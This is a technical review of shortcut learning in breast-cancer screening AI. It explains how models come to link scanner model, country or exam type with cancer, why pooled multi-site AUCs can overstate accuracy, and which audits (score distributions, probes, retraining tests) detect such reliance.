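Developers often train on equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers, because otherwise almost all the training images would show healthy breasts. This does not remove the shortcut. Suppose the sampling multiplies the number of cancers by a and the number of non-cancers by b at every source. The odds of cancer at each source are then multiplied by a/b. This adds log(a/b) to every source's log prior odds, so the differences between sources do not change.

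The table below applies this to the screening exams in the training set, with 1,000 images drawn in each of two ways.

| Sampling | British cancers | British non-cancers | American cancers | American non-cancers | British odds ÷ American odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 4,424 | 10,492 | 850 | 93,513 | 46 |
| Classes equal overall | 419 | 50 | 81 | 450 | 46 |
| Classes equal within each source | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1 |

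Even when the numbers of cancers and non-cancers are equal overall, 89% of the British images are cancers, compared with 15% of the American images. Tsue and colleagues trained their original model on batches with equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers, but it still gave higher scores to British exams. Zufiria and colleagues also balanced the classes, and their network still failed.

Balancing within each source, so that the ratio of cancers to non-cancers is the same at every source, brings the gap to zero. The ratio doesn't have to be one to one. In the example, however, each American cancer has to appear about five times as often as each British one, and this repetition makes it easier for a model to memorise individual images. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes an alternative that changes the training objective instead of the sample, by subtracting the logarithm of how common each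 combination of label and source is.

Either method removes only the links someone has thought to list. After balancing by country, the odds of cancer are still about 3.5 times as high with the newer Hologic machine as with the older one in the British screening data, and about 2.5 times as high in the American data. In the unbalanced pool, the older machine was the one associated with cancer, so balancing by country removes the link between country and cancer but reverses the link between machine and cancer.

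### When the cue is legitimate

Using an image's source is sometimes correct. If one clinic really sees more cancer than another, the same shadow is more likely to be cancer at the first clinic, and a model that ignores this will give less accurate probabilities. Tsue and colleagues accept that the link between diagnostic exams and cancer could count as a valid signal.

The British cue cannot be justified in the same way, because the 31.4% reflects how researchers selected the exams. In ordinary screening, the share of cancers is about 0.9% in both countries, so the difference in log prior odds would be close to zero in real use, compared with 3.8 in the training data.

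Even a genuine link between machine and cancer can change. Suppose a hospital uses machine A for diagnostic exams and machine B for screening, with the American cancer prevalences of 10.2% and 0.9%. A model can learn to multiply the odds of cancer by about 12 for images from machine A. If the hospital later moves machine A to the screening unit, the model will still multiply the odds by about 12, and many healthy women will get high scores.

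A cue can also predict disease at every site and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model that scores portable chest X-rays higher because pneumonia is more common in patients who get them. The doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows how ill the patient is. Likewise, if a mammography model raised its score whenever it detected a spot-compression device, the increase would only reflect the radiologist's existing suspicion.

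*Beyond Invariance* proposes keeping the cue but adjusting for it. The model predicts the label and the source together, and its outputs can then be reweighted when the link between the two changes. This assumes that each combination of label and source looks the same as in training, so it would not help with a machine model absent from the training data.

### Confounded test sets

Test sets come from the same hospitals and archives, so they can have the same faults. In *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*, Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues (2026) evaluated a commercial product, MammoScreen, on 1,816 American women, 670 of whom had cancer. They compared its scores on standard mammograms with those on tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles. Both sites that supplied exams used Hologic machines, but all the malignant cases came from one site.

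MammoScreen's training exams came from Europe, so the model can't have learned to associate that American site with cancer. But a difference between the sites could still distort the test results. If image processing at the site with the cancers raised scores, more cancers would cross the threshold and the measured sensitivity would be too high. For masses on standard mammograms, the reported sensitivity of 74% comes from one site, while the specificity of 63% may come partly or wholly from the other. This problem matters less for the study's main question, which is how well the two kinds of score agree for the same lesion.

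A test on images from a new hospital can be just as hard to interpret. In *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023) tested four published models on 191 women with cancer and 191 without from Tampere, Finland. They matched the two groups by age, screening year and machine, so none of these could help a model tell the groups apart. The models' AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.69, compared with the 0.88 to 0.95 their developers had reported.

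Losing a shortcut could explain some of that drop, but several other things changed at the same time. The women were Finnish, and their images came from Philips and GE machines. The study excluded women with symptoms or earlier breast cancer, which probably made the remaining cancers harder to find. Matching by age also removed a real risk factor along with any false cue. The researchers scored single images, whereas the developers' figures were for whole patients. Running the same models on unmatched women from Tampere would have shown how much of the drop came from the matching.

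## How pooled test sets overstate accuracy

The original model that Tsue and colleagues trained reached an AUC of 0.945 (95% confidence interval 0.936 to 0.954) on the pooled American and British screening exams. Its AUC was 0.838 (0.792 to 0.878) on the American exams alone and 0.892 (0.875 to 0.906) on the British exams alone. The pooled AUC is higher than both, though one would expect it to fall between them, and this discrepancy is called the AUC paradox. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the pooled confidence interval does not overlap with the other two.

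Pooled testing had also overstated accuracy for chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on images from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set, higher than the model's score at either site.

### Four comparisons in one number

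Pooling changes no exam and no score, but it does change which exams the AUC compares. Suppose hospital A has few cancers and hospital B has many, and a model gives these scores:

| | Cancer exams | Non-cancer exams | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 3 of 4 |
| Hospital B | 58, 73, 83, 93 | 63 | 3 of 4 |

The model's AUC is 0.75 at each hospital but 0.88 when the two test sets are pooled. Pooling gives five cancers and five non-cancers, or 25 pairs. Eight of these are the pairs in the table, and the model still ranks six of them correctly. Another 16 pair a cancer from B with a non-cancer from A. The model ranks all 16 correctly because B's lowest cancer score (58) is above A's highest non-cancer score (50). The last pairs A's cancer (40) with B's non-cancer (63), which the model ranks incorrectly. The total is 22 correct pairs out of 25, or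 0.88.

Suppose a software update at hospital B lowers every score there by 50 points. B's own AUC is still 0.75. But B's cancers now score 8, 23, 33 and 43, and they score higher than A's non-cancers in only 8 of 16 comparisons, while A's cancer now scores higher than B's non-cancer. The total number of correctly ranked pairs drops to 15 of 25, and the pooled AUC to 0.60.

The general formula comes from work on fairness in risk scores by Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Write AUCᵢⱼ for the probability that a random cancer exam from source i scores higher than a random non-cancer exam from source j. Then

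pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(source i | cancer) × P(source j | non-cancer) × AUCᵢⱼ.

By definition, a pooled AUC compares cancers and non-cancers drawn independently, so the probability of each combination of sources is the share of cancers from one source multiplied by the share of non-cancers from the same or another source. Two sources give four combinations, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) lists in full. Two of these give the AUCs within each source. The other two compare exams across sources, which no single-source test does. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the pooled AUC is a weighted average of the four AUCs and can't exceed the largest. But it can easily exceed both within-source AUCs if the cross-source comparisons are easy and numerous.

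### The American and British pairs

The pooled screening test set has 590 British and 102 American cancers, and 1,290 British and 11,491 American non-cancers. Multiplying these out gives about 8.8 million pairs:

| Cancer from | Non-cancer from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 6,779,690 | 76.7% | 0.976 (calculated) |
| US | US | 1,172,082 | 13.3% | 0.838 |
| UK | UK | 761,100 | 8.6% | 0.892 |
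| US | UK | 131,580 | 1.5% | 0.609 (calculated) |

More than three quarters of the pairs consist of a British cancer and an American non-cancer. Anything that raises British scores overall will help the model rank these pairs correctly, even if it has nothing to do with tumours. A rule that gave every British exam a 1 and every American exam a 0 would rank all of these pairs correctly and get only the 1.5% in the bottom row wrong. If ties within each country count as half, the rule's pooled AUC would be 0.876, which is higher than the real model's AUC on American exams.

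Tsue and colleagues built two test subsets to examine the cross-country comparisons separately. The bias-aligned subset contains cancers from the higher-prevalence source (British) and non-cancers from the lower-prevalence source (American). If a model treats the look of British images as a sign of cancer, that shortcut favors the right answer on every pair in this subset. The bias-conflicting subset contains the remaining exams, American cancers and British non-cancers, where the same shortcut favors the wrong answer on every pair.

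They report that the AUC on the bias-aligned subset was 0.367 higher than on the bias-conflicting one. Together with the pooled AUC, this is enough to work out both values. Let x be the bias-aligned AUC and y the bias-conflicting AUC. The two within-country terms contribute 0.1878 to the pooled figure, so

0.7666x + 0.0149y + 0.1878 = 0.945, and x − y = 0.367.

The solution is x = 0.976 and y = 0.609.

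The estimate of x is quite secure, because the bias-conflicting pairs carry so little weight that x would have to lie between 0.968 and 0.988 whatever the value of y. The estimate of y is much less precise, because it depends on the reported gap and on just 102 American cancers. The low weight of the bias-conflicting pairs also means that the pooled AUC would fall by less than 0.01 if y fell from 0.609 to zero, which would be a complete failure on the bias-conflicting subset.

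The four AUCs also show that the paradox arises because the model gave healthy British women higher scores than healthy American women. The same 590 British cancers have an AUC of 0.892 against British non-cancers and 0.976 against American ones, so the American non-cancers must have lower scores. Similarly, the AUC for American cancers falls from 0.838 against American non-cancers to 0.609 against British ones.

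The British women were older, which may explain some of this, but probably not all, because cancer is about equally common in ordinary screening in the two countries.

### When pooling inflates AUC and when it deflates it

To find out when the paradox occurs, Tsue and colleagues simulated two datasets on which a model is equally accurate. In Set 0, non-cancer and cancer scores follow normal distributions with means 0 and a, respectively, both with standard deviation 1. Set 1 is identical except that every score is higher by a constant m, which they call the model bias. The AUC within each set is Φ(a/√2), whatever m is.

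They fixed the prevalence in Set 0 at 20% and varied it in Set 1 from 10% to 99%, with m between 0 and 4. Each point on their plots averages 100 simulations, with 10,000 to 40,000 exams in each set. They also proved a formula for the result. If p₁ is the share of all cancers that come from Set 1, and p₀ is the share of all non-cancers that do, then

pooled AUC − AUC within each set = (1 − p₀)p₁ × [Φ((a + m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)] + p₀(1 − p₁) × [Φ((a − m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)].

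The first term is the gain from bias-aligned pairs, and the second, which is negative, is the loss from bias-conflicting pairs. The table applies the formula to two sets of equal size, with an AUC of 0.80 within each and a prevalence of 20% in Set 0.

| Prevalence in Set 1 (higher scores) | m = 0 | m = 0.4 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
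| 5% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Pooling inflates the AUC when the set with higher scores also has a much higher prevalence. It deflates the AUC when that set has a lower or equal prevalence, though with equal prevalence the effect is too small to matter when m is below about 0.4. If the scores have no offset, pooling two equally accurate sets like these does not change the AUC, whatever their prevalences.

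When prevalence is equal, pooling deflates the AUC because the offset lowers the AUC of conflicting pairs more than it raises that of aligned pairs. With an AUC of 0.80 and m = 1, aligned pairs gain 0.14 and conflicting pairs lose 0.25, so the effects cancel when there are about 1.8 aligned pairs for every conflicting one. The ratio of aligned to conflicting pairs equals the odds of cancer in Set 1 divided by the odds in Set 0. If prevalence is 20% in Set 0, the effects therefore cancel when prevalence in Set 1 is about 31%, or about 41% with m = 2. The American and British test set has about 52 aligned pairs for every conflicting one, so pooling inflates its AUC at any plausible offset.

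*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example in which pooling understates accuracy. The groups are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each case's score is four times its group number, plus one if the case is positive. Within every group, the score ranks all positive cases above all negative ones. But if half the cases in each group are positive, the pooled AUC is only 0.75 for two groups of equal size and 0.67 for three.

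Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and Tsue and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. Their results allow a rough check. If all four score distributions in the American and British data are normal with the same spread, an m of about 1.05 reproduces the pooled AUC of 0.945, meaning that British exams score about one standard deviation higher than American ones. The model predicts a gap of 0.38 between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting AUCs, and the reported gap is 0.367. A uniform upward shift in British scores can therefore account for nearly all of the paradox.

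### The relation to Simpson's paradox

Tsue and colleagues describe the AUC paradox as a manifestation of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two things reverses when a population is divided into groups. A better fit is the amalgamation paradox, in which an association is stronger (or weaker) in the whole population than in any of its parts. The model ranks cancers above non-cancers more often than not in both countries and in the pool, so the relationship doesn't reverse. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) distinguishes the amalgamation paradox from other relatives of Simpson's paradox.

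Yule's association paradox is another related effect, in which an association appears in the pooled data but not within the groups. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic example on a square map. Across the whole map, a point's horizontal position predicts whether it lies in a dense region with an AUC of 0.73, but the AUCs within the map's two parts are 0.47 and 0.50. The rule that scores mammograms by country alone similarly has an AUC of 0.5 within each country and 0.876 in the pooled set.

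A developer who compares two models by pooled AUC can choose the one that is worse in every country tested. When Tsue and colleagues balanced their training data by country, the AUC rose on both the American and the British exams, but the pooled AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.920.

Such reversals also occur outside mammography. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating how likely a language model's answers are to be wrong, using saved answers from four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method did better than the other on every task but worse on some mixture of the tasks. The exact count is uncertain because answers were labeled correct or incorrect by automatic text matching, and checking the labels changed several of the reversals they examined.

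The AUC can also be lower in every group than in the whole population when a model uses no shortcut. *Analyses within risk strata overestimate gain in discrimination* describes an example involving coronary artery calcium scores, which help predict heart disease. Patients were divided into groups using the same risk model whose discrimination was being measured. Patients within a group therefore had similar predicted risks, which made it harder for the model to distinguish those with higher risk from those with lower risk. Dividing mammograms by age could have a similar effect. A pooled AUC higher than the AUC in every group is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but not proof of one. In the American and British case, the stronger evidence is that the difference in prevalence came from how researchers assembled the data.

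### Exam types and machine models

Tsue and colleagues found a second AUC paradox within the American data. The model they had balanced by country had an AUC of 0.861 on screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic exams, but 0.903 on the two together. Diagnostic exams supplied 327 of the 429 cancers, while screening exams supplied 11,491 of the 14,382 non-cancers. As a result, 61% of the cancer and non-cancer pairs compared in the pooled AUC had a diagnostic cancer and a screening non-cancer, and only 5% had a screening cancer and a diagnostic non-cancer.

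The link between exam type and cancer is real, but the pooled accuracy figure is misleading for a screening programme, which has to find cancers among screening exams alone.

Pooling exam types in the British data hid the model's weakness on diagnostic exams, though it produced no paradox. The AUCs were 0.918 for screening exams, 0.764 for diagnostic exams and 0.915 for both combined. The pooled AUC is almost as high as the screening AUC because there were only 243 diagnostic exams. Pairs in which both exams were diagnostic made up about 1% of all pairs, so the model's poor ranking of those exams had little effect on the pooled AUC.

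The two Hologic machine models produced no paradox either. Tsue and colleagues tested this on a later version of the model, trained only on screening exams:

| | Older machine (Selenia) | Newer machine (Selenia Dimensions) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.925 | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| UK | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

In both countries, the newer machine had the higher prevalence and the model still tended to give its exams higher scores, so both conditions for the paradox were present. Tsue and colleagues suggest that one of the machines in each country may have contributed too few exams. The pair counts support this for the British data, where 88% of pairs compare two exams from the older machine and the pooled AUC matches that machine's. In the American data, 30% of pairs are bias-aligned, which allows more inflation, but 9% are bias-conflicting. That is about three aligned pairs for every conflicting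 one, compared with 52 when the two countries are pooled. The American result is also imprecise because only 14 of the cancers came from the older machine.

The study shows that pooling countries and exam types can inflate an AUC. Every exam in these screening test sets came from a Hologic machine, so the study does not measure the effect of combining Hologic, GE and Siemens images. That effect could be larger, because images differ more between manufacturers than between two Hologic models, but it would still depend on how cancers were distributed among the machines and how far the scores shifted.

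Pooling inflates an AUC only if the source affects the model's final score, and a model's features can reveal the source without this happening. In the mixed test sets that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used, every normal exam came from Newfoundland, so there were no bias-conflicting pairs, yet the AUCs stayed at about 0.65.

### Reading an AUC from several sites

A single AUC from a multi-site study is hard to interpret without each site's AUC and its numbers of cancers and non-cancers. With the counts, a reader can work out how many of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC match a cancer from one site with a non-cancer from another, as a share of all pairs. With the site AUCs as well, the reader can calculate a centre-adjusted AUC, which is the average of the site AUCs weighted by each site's share of the cancers. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct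 Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends this measure in place of the pooled AUC. It excludes comparisons between sites.

For the original mammography model,

(590 × 0.892 + 102 × 0.838) / 692 = 0.884,

which is 0.061 lower than the pooled AUC. The average still needs care, because 85% of its weight comes from the British exams. A hospital in St. Louis would learn more from the 0.838.

For the pivotal trials that developers submit to regulators, Tsue and colleagues suggest another approach, balancing prevalence across the sites in the pool. Discarding exams to do this would be wasteful, because matching the American prevalence would leave only about 11 of the 590 British cancers. Giving each British cancer a smaller weight has the same effect on the expected AUC and keeps all the data. With the four AUCs from the table of pairs, the reweighted pooled AUC is 0.83, slightly below the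 figure for either country. The same scores on the same exams can therefore yield a pooled AUC of 0.945 or 0.83, depending on the mix.

Tsue and colleagues also changed the proportion of British exams while keeping the test set the same size. The original model's AUC rose sharply as soon as they added any British exams, peaked when these made up about 30% of the set, and then fell. They argue that if a model ignored the source of the exams, its AUC would follow a straight line between its values for the two countries.

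AUCs calculated separately for each site can't detect an offset between sites. Kallus and Zhou give an example from criminal justice, using a score trained on American data to rank people who did not reoffend above those who reoffended violently. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests that it performed about equally well for both groups. But it ranked a Black non-reoffender above a white violent reoffender with probability 0.604, and a white non-reoffender above a Black violent reoffender with probability 0.813.

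Reporting sensitivity and specificity for each site at a shared threshold would reveal a mammography model that gives higher scores to everyone at one hospital, which comparing each site's AUC would not.

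## Testing whether a model relies on the machine

Tsue and colleagues tested each suspected shortcut for what they call dataset bias (an association with cancer in the data) and model bias (model scores that follow that association). A shortcut is a plausible explanation only if both are present. The table lists their tests and several others.

| Test | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
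| Prevalence by machine | Labels and file headers | Share of cancers for each machine | Whether the model uses the link |
| Score distributions by machine | Scores, labels, machine | Distance between machines, separately for cancers and non-cancers | Why the scores differ |
| Bias-aligned against bias-conflicting exams | Scores, labels, machine | Gap between two AUCs | Unequal accuracy also changes the gap |
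| Results by machine | Scores, labels, machine, one threshold | AUC, sensitivity and false-positive rate for each machine | Machine and hospital often coincide |
| Markers or background only | Images with the breast erased | AUC for cancer | Cues inside the breast |
| Probe | The cancer model's features | AUC for identifying the machine | Whether the score depends on those features |
| Manufacturer left out of training | Images from several manufacturers | Accuracy on the unfamiliar one | Links between cancer and familiar machines |
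| Same women on two machines | Paired exams | Change in each woman's score | Why the score changed |

### Cancer rates by machine

Comparing the share of cancers on each machine doesn't require a model. In Tsue and colleagues' screening data for training, the odds of cancer were about 46 times as high for British images as for American ones. Other collections are much more even. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, audited models on EMBED, from Emory University, and on a dataset that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a 2022 competition. Among machines with at least 100 positive images, 2.3% to 3.5% of images were positive in EMBED and 1.9% to 2.6% in the RSNA data. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.5 at most, so a model would gain little from recognising the machine. (A positive image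 in their EMBED analysis is one that a radiologist graded suspicious or worse, which is not the same as a biopsy-proven cancer.)

These counts are reassuring only if they cover all the data the model learned from. The RSNA model had also trained on five other collections, including the Chinese dataset CMMD, which has no normal exams. The EMBED model started from the RSNA model's weights. Either model could have learned a link between image appearance and cancer that doesn't exist in the data used for the audit.

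Counts by manufacturer can also be too coarse to show imbalances between individual machines. In the Galician data from Zufiria and colleagues, counts were fairly even for three of the four manufacturers but uneven across machines.

### Scores within cancers and within non-cancers

If one machine's exams include more cancers, their average score will be higher even when the model ignores the machine. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for cancers and non-cancers. Tsue and colleagues summarised it with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. For machines A and B,

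D = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of exams scoring t or lower. Among non-cancers, D is the largest difference in false-positive rate that any shared threshold could produce. Among cancers, it is the largest difference in sensitivity.

If scores from two machines are normally distributed with the same spread, and one machine's scores average m standard deviations higher, the distance between them is D = 2Φ(m/2) − 1. The shift of about 1.05 standard deviations estimated earlier for British exams gives a distance of 0.40. At the threshold where the gap is largest, the percentage of healthy women flagged by the model would be 40 points higher for British women than for American women. Tsue and colleagues found that British exams scored higher both with and without cancer, and that the distances shrank when they balanced the training data by country.

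Small groups make the test unreliable. The American test set has only 14 cancers from the older Hologic machine and 88 from the newer one. With so few, the distance would exceed about 0.39 one time in twenty by chance, so the test can detect only a very large difference.

The direction of a difference in scores can help identify its cause, which the difference alone doesn't show. Schueppert and colleagues trained a model on EMBED to separate normal images from all others, including benign findings. Triangular skin markers, which indicate a lump that can be felt, appeared in 8% of the non-normal images and 1% of the normal ones. The model classified images with these markers as positive almost regardless of what else they contained, as expected if it used the markers as a shortcut.

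The model also raised too many false alarms on images with breast implants. Implants appeared in only 2% of the non-normal images and 3% of the normal ones, so they were not a useful sign of disease for the model to learn. More likely, it was bad at classifying images with implants, since its AUC on them was 0.72, compared with 0.86 overall.

### Bias between the two Hologic models

The gap between the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting AUCs is another measure of the same kind of score difference. Tsue and colleagues measured this gap for the two Hologic machines, using the AI model they had balanced by country and trained only on screening exams. The bias-aligned subset had cancers from the newer machine and non-cancers from the older one. The gap was 0.083 in the American data and 0.102 in the British data.

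These look small beside the original gap of 0.367 between countries, and close to the 0.092 that remained after balancing. But the gap also depends on how accurate the model is within each source. Let A₁ be the AUC within the source with higher prevalence and A₀ the AUC within the other. If scores are normal with equal spread, and healthy exams from the first source score m standard deviations higher, then

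gap = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A₁) + m/√2) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(A₀) − m/√2).

With no shift, the gap equals A₁ − A₀, which is zero only when the two AUCs are equal. Solving for m gives the last column of this table.

| Comparison | A₁ | A₀ | Gap | Shift in healthy exams (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British against American, original model | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.367 | 1.0 |
| British against American, after balancing | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.092 | 0.1 |
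| Newer against older Hologic, US | 0.860 | 0.925 | 0.083 | 0.6 |
| Newer against older Hologic, UK | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.102 | 0.6 |

By this calculation, balancing removed most of the difference between countries, but the final model showed a considerable difference between machines. With a shift of 0.6, a threshold that flags 5% of healthy women on the older machine would flag about 14% on the newer one.

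The estimates for the two countries agree, but both depend on few exams. The American bias-conflicting subset has 14 cancers, and the British one has 31 non-cancers. The figures also don't show that the model learned a shortcut. Their direction is consistent with one, since the newer machine had more cancers in training, but the healthy women imaged on that machine may also have differed in age or breast density.

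### Equal AUCs and unequal errors

An audit that compares results by machine needs the sensitivity and false-positive rate at one shared threshold as well as the AUC, because shifting all of a machine's scores by the same amount doesn't change the AUC for its images.

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network on EMBED to distinguish dense from non-dense breasts. At a shared threshold, its sensitivity was between 91% and 92% for each of the three manufacturers, but its false-positive rate was 6.9% for Fujifilm, 10.0% for Hologic and 17.0% for GE.

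They also divided the images into three random groups, whose false-positive rates ranged from 10.4% to 10.6%. This control shows how much variation to expect by chance.

The cause of GE's higher rate is less clear. The share of dense breasts was similar for all three manufacturers (47% to 51%), so treating GE images as a sign of density would have done little to improve the network's predictions. A simple upward shift in scores would have raised sensitivity on GE images too. The network probably separated dense from non-dense breasts less well on them. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since GE supplied 8% of the images and Fujifilm only 3%.

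Kundu and colleagues' audit of the RSNA data shows a different difficulty. These are the four machines with at least 100 positive images:

| Machine | Hospital site | Positive images | AUC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 154 | 0.953 | 59% | 0.33% |
| 29 | 2 | 161 | 0.938 | 59% | 0.49% |
| 48 | 2 | 179 | 0.951 | 65% | 0.55% |
| 49 | 1 | 614 | 0.911 | 46% | 1.19% |

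On machine 49, the model raised more false alarms and found fewer cancers, so changing the threshold could not fix both problems. But no machine in the dataset appears at both sites, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the hospital. The three machines at site 2 gave similar results, which may be due to the hospital or to similarities between the machines.

Kundu and colleagues report no significant difference between these machines, but a significance test on only four rounds of cross-validation can easily miss a real difference. They also found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the hospital's association was 0.010 with the labels and 0.026 with the model's predictions, so the rate of positive predictions varied more between hospitals than the rate of cancer did.

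Rare machines cause the opposite problem. In EMBED, sensitivity was significantly lower on GE's Senographe Pristina, but that machine supplied only 19 positive images.

### Markers and background alone

The network that Tsue and colleagues trained on view markers alone had an AUC of 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736) on the American data and 0.542 (0.514 to 0.572) on the British data.

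The higher cancer rate among American images without a marker probably explains only part of the AUC of 0.691. In the American test images, predicting cancer whenever the marker was missing would give an AUC of about 0.59. The network may also have used the marker's wording, brightness or position, although some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.691 could come from combining several images of each woman. In the British images, cancer was about equally common with and without a marker, so the same rule would give an AUC of 0.50.

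The experiment shows that the markers carried usable information about cancer, but not that a network given the whole image would use them. It also can't detect cues within the breast, such as noise or contrast. Tsue and colleagues trained all their later models on images without markers, so none of those models could have relied on this cue.

Heatmaps are another way to look for reliance on the background. Zufiria and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions contributing most to a prediction, to exams their network had classified correctly. It highlighted the background, bright borders and, in one exam with a visible mass, the curve of the breast. This is consistent with the network's failure on exams from balanced machines. A cue spread evenly across the image, such as film grain, would be much harder to recognise on a heatmap.

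### Probes on the model's features

A probe tests whether a cancer model's internal features can be used to identify the machine that took an image. Tsue and colleagues ran each image through the model and took the 1,280 numbers it computes just before the final score. They fitted a logistic regression to these numbers on the validation images and measured its AUC on the test images. For comparison, the last column gives the AUCs of the networks they trained directly on the images.

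| What the probe predicts | Original model | Balanced by country | Balanced, screening exams only | Network trained on the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.872 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.954 |
| Exam type | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.642 | 0.798 |
| Machine model | 0.669 | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.978 |

Balancing by country made the dataset harder to identify from the features but made the machine model easier to identify, so suppressing one cue can evidently make another easier to detect. Removing diagnostic exams then made the exam type and machine model harder to identify, but made the dataset slightly easier to identify again.

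The increase for the machine model is probably larger than it looks. Most British exams came from the older machine, so a probe can partly identify the machine by identifying the country. Based on the screening counts, information about country alone would give an AUC for the machine of about 0.61 in the original model and 0.56 in the balanced model. The measured AUCs are higher than these by 0.06 and 0.17, respectively.

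One possible reason is that balancing by country reversed the link between machine and cancer. The difference could also be partly due to chance. Retraining the same network from a different random start can change its features, and the study's narrow confidence intervals account only for variation from the choice of test images.

### Why readable information need not be used

The model computes its final score from a weighted sum of the features, w·z + b, where z is the list of 1,280 numbers. Suppose the machine changes the features by an amount u for which w·u = 0. Then

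w·(z + u) + b = w·z + b.

This change lets the probe identify the machine but doesn't affect the score. A probe can use any combination of the 1,280 features, whereas the score depends on only one combination. Comparing score distributions by machine is therefore the more direct test, because it measures the combination that affects patients. A network might even need some information about the machine to interpret grey levels correctly.

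Research on language models has reached similar conclusions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode properties of language that their task doesn't require. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a stricter test called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information a probe has found and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Using this method in 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to the information's importance for the task.

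A probe's failure to identify the machine from a model's features doesn't prove that the model is independent of the machine either. Zufiria and colleagues trained one version of their network so that a second network could no longer identify the machine from its features. The first network's AUC on exams from balanced machines was still only 0.551. Its features could still have reflected the hospital, the women's ages or some other cue.

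Plots of features can mislead in the same way. In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues used several pretrained networks to extract features from ten mammography datasets, then trained simple classifiers on those features. Features from MammoCLIP, which was pretrained on mammograms, formed clear clusters by dataset, while those from GLORIA, which was pretrained on X-rays, did not. But both did badly on unfamiliar datasets, where the average F1 score for diagnosis, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.73 to 0.32 for MammoCLIP and from 0.68 to 0.28 for GLORIA. Some datasets lacked whole categories of diagnosis, which may account for part of both declines.

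### Separating a shortcut from harder cases

A model's results can differ between machines even if it isn't using the machine as a shortcut, because the cancers are harder to detect, the women are different or the images are unfamiliar. The best way to isolate a shortcut is to change the link between machine and label in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia by varying how cases were split between two hospital systems.

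Stanley and colleagues deliberately linked manufacturer to label by changing the training labels of 30% of the women in the second-densest category from dense to non-dense, for one manufacturer at a time. When they mislabelled GE images, sensitivity fell from 91% to 78% on GE but stayed at 91% on Hologic. The women and the test images were the same, so the network must have learned a different rule for GE. When the researchers instead mislabelled women in one of the random groups, sensitivity stayed at 91% in all three groups, because the network could not tell the groups apart and so could not learn a separate rule for one.

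Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed how much a model encoded a cue instead of changing the labels. They gave a chest X-ray model a second task, predicting the patient's age, and varied whether training rewarded or penalised it for encoding age. Each experiment used 125 models. If differences in accuracy between age groups grow as the model encodes more about age, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

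They ran the experiment on one dataset where they had strengthened the link between age and disease, and on another where they had removed it. Unfairness increased with the encoding of age in the first (a rank correlation of 0.67 in strength) but not significantly in the second. Some models from the two datasets encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe would have given similar results for them. Yet their accuracy differed by 47% per decade of age where the link was strengthened and by 1.6% where it was removed.

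The method gave a different result for a skin-disease model. The model encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on the disparity. The researchers concluded that shortcut learning was not the main cause. They applied the method to age and race. Using it for mammography machines would require retraining the model many times, which a developer could do but a hospital with a finished product can't.

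Leaving a manufacturer out of training doesn't directly test whether a model relies on the machine, because the model can't have learned to associate that manufacturer with cancer. A loss of accuracy probably comes from unfamiliar images or harder cases, unless the new machine's images resemble those of a familiar one. The cases can matter as much as the images. One collection used in *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* had the youngest patients in the study, and 55% of its masses were benign and 15% were less than 5 mm across. Poor results on that collection would be weak evidence that the machine was the cause.

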